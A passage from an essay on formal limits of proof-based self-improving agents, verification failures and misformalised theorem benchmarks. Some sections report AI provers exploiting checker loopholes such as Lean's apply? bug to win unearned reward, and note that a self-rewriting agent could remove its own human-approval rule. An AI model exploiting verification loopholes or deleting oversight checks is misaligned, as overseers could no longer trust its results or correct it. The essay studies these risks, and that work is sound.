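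Weaver's remedy is a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. They also don't assume that every statement containing the term is either true or false. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. It avoids a contradiction because it can't go from "this system's consistency is assertible" to "this system is consistent". The designer has to decide that M may act on assertible statements.

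Weaver proves that the enlarged system yields no false statement of arithmetic if the original axioms are true. He also shows that the enlarged system proves all its own theorems assertible, but this result doesn't depend on the axioms being true. If the original system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the enlarged system still proves that all its theorems are assertible, including the false axiom. So a designer can't use such a proof to tell whether the axioms are true.

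### Adding consistency statements one at a time

A designer who faced the Gödel prior could keep adding consistency axioms, first for PA and then for each enlarged system. Each step assumes that the system so far is consistent, which the system itself can't prove. Logicians had studied such sequences long before anyone applied them to agents.

In 1939 Alan Turing extended the process beyond the finite steps by collecting all their axioms into a single system and adding the axiom that this system is consistent. He proved that every true statement of the form "for all n, n passes this test" has a proof in the resulting system. The proof depends on how one describes the collected system, so the result does not get around Gödel's first theorem.

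Goldbach's conjecture shows how this works. Write a program that lists the axioms from all the finite steps, and between axioms tests the even numbers one by one. If it ever finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it also lists the axiom "the system this program lists is consistent". Call the listed system G, and add the axiom "G is consistent". The enlarged system proves the conjecture:

1. Suppose the conjecture is false.
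2. The program then finds a counterexample, so "G is consistent" is one of G's axioms.
3. G therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem G is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the added axiom, so the conjecture is true.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, G is inconsistent and the added axiom is false. So to know that the axiom is safe, one must already know that the conjecture is true, and the long sequence of consistency statements does not help establish that.

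In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved a stronger result by adding an axiom at each step that asserts soundness instead of consistency. Every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof at some stage, if one describes the infinite stages suitably. No program can choose all the right descriptions, because such a program could list every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. An agent that extends its own axioms in this way therefore needs someone to tell it which descriptions to trust.

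### What an outsider's trust adds

Schmidhuber (2005) argued that limits on provability "should not worry us", because people can't do much either without a proof that a rewrite is useful. But people who trust a system can sometimes prove what the system can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a formal version of this claim in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented at FORC 2026.

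One theorem rules out a system that is accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people trusts a system if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main example is a system A that judges whether programs always halt. They construct a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A's run on P. G first checks that the record is genuine. If the record ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, G halts at once. The theorem follows in three steps:

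1. If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only after A has correctly judged that P halts.
2. A can never give this verdict on G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that verdict, and G's output would have to differ from itself.
3. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always halts, but A can't solve this case.

A version with a time limit is closer to what a real agent faces. For any limit t, some program has a short proof that it doesn't halt within t steps if A is accurate. A itself can't reach this conclusion in much less than t steps. Replacing definite answers with probabilities doesn't help either. Even if A's stated probability of halting only has to be within 0.25 of the true one, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but for which A always answers "don't know".

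Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases and that A may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. One can build a new system that handles G, but the same construction then gives a program that the new system cannot handle.

People solve the case because they assume that A is accurate, an assumption A can't use in the same way. Without it they can prove only "if A is accurate, then G always halts", which a proof-based A could prove too. The theorem is therefore less a comparison of people with machines than its name suggests. If A is not accurate, people's proof is unsound. For example, if A wrongly judges that some program halts, G may run that program forever, even though everyone who trusts A has a short proof that G always halts. The definition of trust allows for this because the assumption may rest on incomplete evidence.

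### Passing the errors on

A complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would let an agent approve a successor with the same axioms and value formula, and let that successor do the same, indefinitely. The generations would agree with one another, but they could all be wrong. If the first agent's axioms state that an 8-bit register can hold the number 256, each successor inherits that axiom, and its maker's approval counts as proof that nothing is wrong.

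The chocolate toy model shows how a false axiom can make even the best of the three rules fail. Suppose X uses T instead of PA, where T is the earlier system consisting of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Let Y be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts every program as its successor. T proves the false statement that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves everything. So T also proves that X would accept any program, including every successor that Y would accept. X therefore accepts Y, and Y accepts N, which says no. Testing Y's own answer would not reveal the problem, because the failure appears only in Y's successor.

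Wei Dai had raised the general point on the second day of the 2004 emails. He wrote that the axioms might have bugs the AI couldn't fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function, and that Schmidhuber didn't seem to address this. Yudkowsky replied, "That's the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell, isn't it?" "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that is safe and beneficial to people. He thought it hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for the omission unless Schmidhuber planned to build the machine.

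Even if every axiom is true, the value formula can still be badly chosen. The parcel robot earns its reward whenever two bits are both 1, so a perfectly trustworthy successor is one that keeps the bits at 1 more reliably. If the designer asked about chocolate only to test whether a program was polite, X can guarantee that its successors will always say yes, but some of them may be rude.

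## Proved statements that turned out wrong, and how statements are checked

Nobody has run AIXItl or a complete Gödel machine, so there is no record of either acting on a false axiom or a badly written value formula. The closest measured cases come from software with a correctness proof, proof checkers, and mathematics, where AI systems now prove formal statements that people wrote.

### Bugs in software with a proof of correctness

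Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several servers work together as if they were one. The developers of each system, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had written a machine-checked proof that the code meets a specification. The study's authors read the code, deliberately disturbed the network and the file system, and found 16 bugs:

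| Origin of the bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | the formula lets a server carry out the same request twice |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | the code assumes that the network never loses a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

The best evidence that proofs work is that Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs in the proved systems for more than eight months and found none. They also counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four well-known systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users.

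Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If Verdi's recovery code got a temporary operating system error when opening a saved copy of the data, it treated the copy as missing, and the server then answered as if its earlier operations had never happened. Like the false axiom about the 8-bit register, these were false assumptions that the proofs relied on. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

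One of the 11 appeared in code generated directly from a function whose proof didn't cover memory use. The function called itself once for each missing log entry and ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The specification bug in IronFleet shows how a formula can omit a property that the program has. The server carries out each request only once, even if it is repeated. Fonseca and colleagues switched this off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug, because "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, doesn't include carrying out requests exactly once as they understand it. In Chapar, a check on a photo-sharing program was supposed to confirm that a photo existed whenever its announcement did, but it tested the announcement again instead, so it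 could never fail.

The bugs in the verification tools could have let any program pass, correct or not. IronFleet came with a prover built for 64-bit machines and libraries built for 32-bit ones, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool read only the first message in the output, missed the crash message, and reported that the program had passed, even when the program asserted "false".

The sample is small, with only 16 bugs from three research prototypes. But all the bugs were at the edges of the proved code, typically in a few hundred lines, so a designer at least knows where to look.

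### When the proof checker is wrong

Mathematicians and programmers write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq. A small core program, the kernel, checks each proof, so bugs in the rest of the software shouldn't matter. Some of these systems have still accepted false theorems.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018) that a sufficiently devious user of Isabelle/HOL could hide a circular definition and prove 1 = 0 from it. Paulson doesn't call this a soundness bug, because he thinks users should take responsibility for their definitions, but he agrees that it needed fixing. Ken Kubota objected on the Isabelle mailing list that the flaw was obviously an inconsistency. Whatever the flaw is called, a proof-based agent could use a proof of 1 = 0 to justify any action.

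Shortcuts in proof checking are another source of errors. A post on the Coq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, lists past soundness bugs in the fast evaluators that Coq uses for long calculations. Lean's native_decide command accepts the result of a compiled program, so users must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of "false" this way.

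The same paper describes a bug in Lean that automatic provers came across. Before version 4.20.0, the search command apply? could report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed at least three proofs that contained this error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with rewards "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are too few to support so general a claim, but they show that a search can find a loophole without anyone pointing it out.

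Carneiro (2018), in the same discussion as Paulson, mentions a popular view that users of the proof assistant HOL Light should take care not to use its known exploits. That may be enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an agent that searches for any accepted proof has no reason to avoid the exploits.

#### A correct proof of a misleading statement

A checker can also verify the right formula but display it misleadingly, a problem Wiedijk (2012) studied in *Pollack-inconsistency*. By the definition Kubota quotes, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed.

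Suppose a proof assistant allows any string as a name, and someone defines a constant called "1" whose value is 0. The kernel correctly proves that 0 equals this constant, but the screen shows "0 = 1", so the user may believe that the kernel has proved something false. If the user types "0 = 1" back in, the system reads "1" as the ordinary number and gets a different formula.

*Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to checking proofs in Lean, notes that protection against such tricks isn't part of the kernel's minimal job. Lean's users can also define their own notation, which makes protection harder. A misleading display could fool a designer who reads VA(p) on a screen before starting the agent, but it wouldn't affect AIXItl, which compares formulas without printing them.

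### AI systems that solved misstated problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Volunteers and researchers then translate many of the problems into Lean for the collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection contains 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures.

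In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Erdős problem 124. Bloom explained in a Lean community discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), that Erdős had published two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which turned out to have a short proof. The harder version, from the original paper, remained open. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the easier version.

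Accounts of this case differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalisation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. Bloom says that the formula correctly expresses a question Erdős asked in at least one source. *Formal Conjectures* adds that the formula at first had an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof didn't use. Bloom's account fits the published versions best. If he is right, the translation was broadly correct and the doubt is about what Erdős meant. Comparing the Lean file with the easier source could not have revealed that.

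Aristotle also proved problem 728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. *Formal Conjectures* uses the same problem as its example of a mathematical error in the source, so someone had to decide what the statement should be before anyone could solve the problem.

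Sometimes an AI disproves a misstated version of a conjecture. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let a language model work on Lean proofs until a checker accepted one or the money ran out. They tried 236 targets that *Formal Conjectures* listed as open and settled eight. Several other attempts produced short disproofs that showed the formal statements were wrong. For instance, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis.

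In a separate experiment, an AI system screened 700 of the problems on Bloom's website and answered in ordinary language. Experts graded 200 of its answers. In a discussion (Myers and Asher 2026), Joseph Myers says that 137 of these were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", so 50 of the 63 technically correct answers didn't meaningfully settle the problem. Myers points out that formal proofs would help separate the 63 from the 137, but would help less in deciding whether an answer had proved anything of interest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include solutions that the system found in the literature.

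### How often formal statements are wrong

Error rates vary with the collection and with what counts as an error. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) audited miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems, and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Most of the formalized problems were also simpler than the originals.

*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its own first release, which experts had reviewed before publication. The audit found 14 that didn't have the intended meaning, and the paper treats this as a lower bound. Only three of them, which were weaker than intended, could let a prover claim an undeserved success. Of the others, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove.

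Over the life of the collection, its maintainers have corrected 291 statements:

| Cause | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The formula misrepresents the text, for instance by omitting a hypothesis | 140 |
| The author overlooked how Lean defines a type or an operation | 103 |
| The text left a convention unstated | 23 |
| The text had changed as later authors repeated it | 15 |
| Lean read the symbols differently from the author, for instance because of misplaced brackets | 9 |
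| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

In one of the 103 cases, the definition of a polynomial with "odd coefficients" required the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every natural number i. But coefficients above the polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by 0. An author who forgets this can write a formula that looks like the textbook's but means something else.

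Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a program to search for such traps in 13 versions of five collections and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the program also produced a machine-checked certificate that the statement was impossible to prove or true for trivial reasons. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so these numbers aren't error rates.

None of these figures measures the errors of automatic formalisation alone, since people wrote some of the statements and programs wrote others. The miniF2F audit did sort the failures of three automatic formalisers by hand, and found wrong, missing or incomplete statements from all three. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one way such errors can go unnoticed. If a language model mistypes a variable's name, Lean by default treats the misspelling as a new variable, and the file still compiles.

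They also tested how correcting faulty statements changes the scores of AI provers. They corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions. Restoring the full strength of statements that were too weak lowered the scores. A collection with both errors can therefore have a plausible average score even though the impossible statements lower it and the weak ones raise it.

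For an agent, the direction of an error matters more than the average error. If a statement the agent has to prove is too strong, it usually has no proof, and the agent only misses an opportunity. If the statement is too weak, the agent acts on a proof that means less than the designer thinks. Axioms, by contrast, are dangerous when they are too strong.

### What each check finds and misses

#### Smaller kernels and second checkers

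The most direct protection against a bad proof is to check it again with a different program. SafeVerify compares a finished Lean proof with the original statement and rejects unfinished steps and added axioms. Another tool, comparator, allows only a conservative set of axioms and blocks commands such as native_decide. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that it doesn't solve every such problem, and give the apply? bug as an example. A second checker can't find an error in the statement, because both checkers receive the same statement.

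#### Lists of axioms

*Formal Conjectures* checks Lean's list of the axioms behind each proof and accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones. This excludes unfinished proofs and those that rely on the compiler. The check has found real problems. One version of a collection called ProverBench accounted for 199 warnings about axioms. If a file states a problem as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

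The list doesn't include definitions or hypotheses, though, so the definition of "odd coefficients" that no polynomial could meet doesn't appear on it. The parcel robot's reward formula would appear on such a list, but it would appear for every proof about rewards, whether or not the formula was good.

#### Expected consequences and known cases

A designer can also test a definition by proving statements that should follow from it, though this finds only errors that someone thought to look for. About 36% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests of this kind. A single test, that x + 1 has odd coefficients, would have exposed the faulty definition.

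Fonseca and colleagues tested IronFleet's specification by combining it with that of a simple counter. They proved that one "add 1" operation could leave the counter at any value, which confirmed that the specification allowed repeated execution. They also damaged the program at random and checked whether verification failed. Their tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, and 8,015 in another, to find damage that still passed verification. Their testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

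*Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI provers on its whole collection, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal faulty statements. This check works best for statements that are too strong, because a short disproof of a famous conjecture is suspicious. A proof of a statement that is too weak looks like a success, as it did with problem 124, until someone asks why the proof was so easy.

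#### Audits by language models

A language model can compare the formula with the original text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with known errors and asked about six types of error in each. The model found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did much worse on mistranslations than on missing conditions.

*Fyan* (2026), a system for formalising whole documents, breaks the comparison into smaller steps. This costs about 0.15 yuan per statement, about 20 times as much as asking a model once. Its designers care most about avoiding missed errors, because these spread to everything that depends on the statement, while a false alarm only leads to another round of repairs.

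#### A second formalisation

Two people can separately translate the same text into formulas and then try to prove the formulas equivalent. If the formulas differ in meaning, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. This method takes a lot of work even when both translations are right. For example, two versions of ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, define a "perfect set" differently. Mathematicians use the two definitions interchangeably, but in Lean someone first has to prove them equivalent.

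If two people translate the same faulty source into formal statements, agreement between their translations proves little. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution it gives to an equation, and careful translators would all reproduce the mistake.

#### Human audit

Mark Adams, who develops the proof assistant HOL Zero, has argued that a large formal proof needs an independent audit. The auditor would examine what the kernel can't check: the final statement, the definitions and axioms behind it, and whether the system displays them faithfully. The auditor wouldn't reread the proof itself, since the machine can check it.

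*LeanMarathon* keeps the target statements in a separate file from the proofs so that the AI can't change a statement to make it easier. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 formal problems, of which 18 were formalised automatically, and Bloom reviewed each of those. Even good reviewers miss errors. The 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit had all passed review by people who knew both Lean and the mathematics.

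### The plan for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), accounts for these problems in its design by dividing a safety proof into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model and specification are among the designer's unchecked inputs in AIXItl and the Gödel machine, but in this design they are separate components that people can examine.

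They describe a range of options for the world model. At the lower end is an uninterpretable simulator learned from data. Better ones are models that experts can read and audit, and the most ambitious is a model with a proof that it simplifies the known laws of physics without contradicting them. AI systems could help draft models and specifications, which people would then review.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as human bodies, that are far too complex to model precisely, and that the necessary measurements don't exist. Even a good proof about a machine would hold only while the machine matched its description, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

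Supporters of the approach answer that a model doesn't need to be precise. An engineer can show that a bridge is safe without knowing the exact strength of every bolt, by assuming a range and allowing a margin. This answer works when people know what they are uncertain about. Verdi's developers, for example, could have allowed for temporary operating system errors only if they had thought of them.

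Results from Lean up to 2026 suggest that the verifier is more reliable than the specification. AI provers can now find proofs for open problems, and checking those proofs takes little compute and is mostly reliable. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes the hope behind such work as a signal that a laptop could compute, which would spare people from auditing every output by hand. They would still have to audit the statements. In mathematics they can compare each statement with a text, but there is no agreed text for a specification of "safe".

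### Checks for an agent without a reader

The same checks would affect two errors from earlier sections differently. One is the false axiom about the 8-bit register. The other is the altered VA(p), which compares a program's claim with the best possible value V* instead of the program's own value.

| Check | False axiom about the register | V* instead of V in VA(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Second proof checker | misses it | misses it |
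| List of axioms | shows that the proof uses it | shows nothing unusual |
| Expected consequences | misses it if the expectations come from the same manual | finds it if someone tests a program that claims 0.9 and takes the action worth 0.1 |
| Trial run | finds it when the register passes 255 | is inconclusive, because low rewards in one environment don't contradict V |
| Second formalisation | misses it if both authors use the same manual | finds it if the other author writes V |
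| Human audit | finds it if the auditor examines the chip | finds it if the auditor notices the asterisk |

No single check is reliable for both.

In the cases from mathematics, people often examined the statement only after the proof. Bloom explained which version of problem 124 Aristotle had solved, and disproofs led people to correct the collection. For this reason, *Formal Conjectures* requires someone to inspect every claimed solution of an open problem. The errors did little harm in the meantime because nothing depended on the results, whereas a proof-based agent would already have acted on them.

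The measured rates don't transfer directly either. Four of the 100 audited statements were impossible to prove. If a Gödel machine had 50 axioms and each independently had a 4% chance of being wrong in a comparable way, the chance of at least one wrong axiom would be about 87%. A designer would probably take more care over 50 axioms than volunteers take over thousands of conjectures, and many of the axioms would be simpler. But the machine searches for rewrites that its axioms imply are beneficial, so it is more likely to use a false axiom that exaggerates a benefit than a random sample of its proofs would suggest. AIXItl has only one formula, VA(p), which is easier to audit, but an error in it affects the admission of every program.

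A designer can check AIXItl's admitted programs by stopping it after step 3, before it receives any input, then running the programs on invented histories and examining those with the highest claims. Program R, whose claim is 0.9 and whose action depends on a digit of π, would stand out. The Gödel machine has no such pause, because it finds its target theorems while it is running. The designer could require a person to approve each rewrite, but if that rule is part of the software, a rewrite could remove it, as with the backup routine in the overflow example.

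## Agents that replace the fixed proof system

A designer who doubts that anyone can find every false axiom might build an agent that doesn't act on proofs. Such an agent could estimate values by running environment programs, assign probabilities to mathematical statements, or test each change to its code before adopting it.

### Approximating AIXI and stopping when time runs out

Leike proposed approximating AIXI directly because the Gödel prior leaves AIXItl with no program to follow. The agent runs environment programs, adds up the rewards each plan earns in them, and acts on the totals when its time runs out. This is an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it and comes close to the correct answer if it has enough time.

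Ties prevent this from working for AIXI itself, as Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.6. The running totals might be 0.58 and 0.59 at one moment and 0.595 and 0.592 at the next, so the agent's preference could keep changing forever. Leike and Hutter therefore accept any action whose value is within ε of the best. The agent estimates each value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate.

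The margin for one choice has to be much smaller than the total loss the designer will accept. Suppose a robot has 100 cycles left and earns a reward of 1 for each cycle it works, and that its value is the average reward per remaining cycle. Resting once lowers the value by only 0.01, so a margin of 0.02 allows it. The same margin allows the robot to rest in each of the first 50 cycles, which loses half of the total reward.

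The anytime agent uses no axioms or proofs, so it counts a reward only after running a program that produces it. A false axiom made AIXItl expect a reward from D, the environment that searches forever for a contradiction in PA. The anytime agent would count no reward from D, because running D produces none.

But the anytime agent can't tell whether it has run for long enough. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine where this matters. After a history that encodes a number n, action a earns 1/2 in every later cycle, while action b earns 1 per cycle if the n-th program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Other environments also contribute to the values, but the better action always leads by at least 1/8. A policy within 1/9 of the best would therefore always choose correctly, and its choices would show which programs halt. No program can determine this for every n, so no program can compute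 such a policy. The anytime agent prefers a until it sees the n-th program halt, then switches to b, so it takes the wrong action if the program halts even one step after the agent's deadline.

Leike suggests speeding up the approximation with Hutter search, a general method for finding fast programs. That method looks for proofs that a faster program computes the same function, so a designer who used it would need axioms again.

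The approximation also needs a formula for value, and one of AIXI's formulas turned out to be wrong. In 2005 Hutter defined the value of an endless future by calculating the value up to cycle m and letting m grow. The formula weights every reward by the probability that the environment is still running in cycle m. Suppose action a earns a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while action b earns 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. Under this formula, action a has value 0 because the environment has stopped by any later cycle, so the agent takes action b. Leike and Hutter use a formula that counts each reward if the environment lasts long enough to give it. They also show that an anytime algorithm can't in general approximate the older value, even to within a margin of error.

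The value of converging to AIXI depends on AIXI's prior. One proposed measure of intelligence is the average reward that a policy earns over all environments, weighted by a prior. Leike proves that if AIXI uses a different, badly chosen prior, its score on this measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. An anytime algorithm with that badly chosen prior would converge to the same poor agent.

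Thompson sampling depends less on the prior. The agent picks an environment at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proves that the value of this policy converges to the best possible value in every environment in a very large class. But the best possible value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has destroyed its prospects while exploring still meets the standard, because no policy could then do better. For a stronger guarantee, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The designer still chooses the reward, and an agent that converges to the best policy for a badly chosen reward will pursue that reward more effectively.

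### UCAI: environments that always answer

Katayama presented Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI) in 2018 and revised the paper in 2019. UCAI excludes environment programs that might run forever, which removes the uncertainty about when to stop. The designer chooses a programming language in which every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus whose type checker rejects any program that could loop forever.

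This lets the agent bound how much the programs it hasn't yet run can contribute. Suppose the total reward is at most 1, and the agent has run programs with 99% of the prior weight. Those programs contribute 0.62 to the value of action a and 0.55 to the value of action b. The remaining programs can add at most 0.01 to either, so a is better. With AIXI's environments, the agent might never reach 99%, because some short programs with large weights may never finish.

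The exact values are sums over infinitely many programs, so they may have infinitely many digits. Katayama uses exact real arithmetic, which produces digits one at a time and never revises them. Ordinary binary digits don't allow this. When a program adds 0.01010… and 0.00101…, the first digit of the sum depends on whether a carry arrives from later digits, and the program may wait for it forever. Katayama therefore allows the digits −1, 0 and 1. The program can write a 1 at once and, if the sum turns out to be slightly smaller, compensate with a −1 later.

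Katayama's first theorem is that if a program can compute a prior's weights digit by digit, a program can also compute the value of each action to any required precision. An anytime algorithm doesn't provide this, because its user never knows how precise the current answer is.

The theorem isn't enough for the agent to choose an action, because comparing two equal values would never finish. Katayama therefore reduces each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for instance less than one part in 2^64. An exact tie then has probability 0 as long as the language has an "if … then … else" construct, so that some environments treat the two actions differently. The second theorem is that, with these changes, a program can compute the best action with probability 1. An agent with a deadline can compare the digits computed so far and choose at random among the actions that are still tied.

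UCAI's prior leaves out some environments that AIXI considers, because no language in which every program terminates can express every computation that terminates. Katayama defends this by pointing out that the real world doesn't complete an unlimited computation within one cycle, though it can simulate any Turing machine over many cycles by storing the intermediate results on a physical tape. This is a good defence for a robot whose cycles have a fixed length. The defence also rules out D, which searches for a contradiction within a single cycle. UCAI's prior still includes an environment that checks another thousand proofs in each cycle, but the agent can simulate that environment and see that it gives no reward before the horizon.

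The claim that UCAI is "more powerful" than AIXItl is less convincing. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, but in Hutter's final algorithm those limits apply to the policies, and the value formula sums over environments of every length. Katayama's comparison fits the brute-force planner that Hutter dropped, and UCAI also plans by brute force.

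UCAI has no formula VA(p) and doesn't search for proofs, but the designer has to rely on the claim that every program in the language terminates. If a bug in the type checker lets a looping program through, the agent may wait forever for the next digit. The designer still chooses the horizon, the rewards and the language, which determines the length and therefore the weight of each environment.

### Logical induction: prices for mathematical statements

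A proof-based agent either treats a statement as established or ignores it, whereas a mathematician might be 95% confident of an unproved conjecture. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because a statement that follows from 1 + 1 = 2 must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has found the derivation.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day a theorem prover adds theorems of some fixed theory to a list, and the market sets a price for every statement. Traders then buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a strategy that a program can compute in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

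Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 11, the trader has risked $5 by then. From that day on, every share is certain to pay $1, so the profit reaches $500 by day 1,000 and grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't, as is the case for this trader. They calculate the possible gains and losses by considering every way of calling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far.

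A trader can profit even from statements that never appear on the list. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together. At least one of A and B is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any theorem prover of this kind. The main difficulty is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a statement might mean "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so between a price at which a trader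 buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The prices of such statements approach 50 cents.

#### Confidence without a proof

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show that if a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the theorems at low prices and profit once they were proved. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

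This helps with the program q in the Gödel prior, which searches for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, the price of "q halts within a billion steps" approaches 0, and the same holds for any computable sequence of time limits. If PA is also sound, it can neither prove nor refute that q ever halts, so the price of "q halts" approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that used these prices could plan on a machine like U′ for as many cycles as it needed, without having to prove that PA is consistent.

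The 2017 paper also contains a result about self-trust, a weaker relative of a principle that Löb's theorem rules out, "if I prove A, then A is true". The obvious version for a logical inductor, "if my future price for A is above p, then A has a probability of at least p", fails for a statement that means "my future price for this statement is below p", because that statement is false whenever its future price is above p.

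Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the condition. Let H be a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the future price of A passes p, and let T be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. For the inductor's expectations E on day n, they prove that

E(T · H) ≳ p · E(H)

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows". If p is 0.9 and the inductor's expected value for H is 0.5, then its expected value for T · H is at least about 0.45. So where the inductor expects its future price to be high, it already expects A to be true at least about 90% of the time.

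This avoids the obstacle that stopped tiling agents from approving successors with the same axioms, though only for beliefs and only in the long run. The result doesn't include a rule for action or the day on which the error becomes small enough to ignore.

#### A claim that the theory proves

A logical inductor can't permanently lower its confidence in a theorem of its underlying theory. It may start with a low price for the theorem, but the price must approach $1. The list of theorems determines what the shares pay, whether or not the theorems are true.

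The results of Garrabrant and colleagues apply to the earlier system T, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because T is consistent. T proves that q will find a contradiction and halt, so the inductor's probability for "q halts" approaches 1. But q never halts, so the inductor's probability for "q halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable function f.

The false axiom's effect on an agent depends on the agent's value formula. If the formula counts a reward however long the environment takes to produce it, as AIXItl's does, the agent comes to expect the reward from D and makes AIXItl's mistake. If the formula counts only rewards that arrive within a billion steps, the agent will eventually value D correctly. A time limit therefore protects the agent from this false axiom, but the designer has to think to include it.

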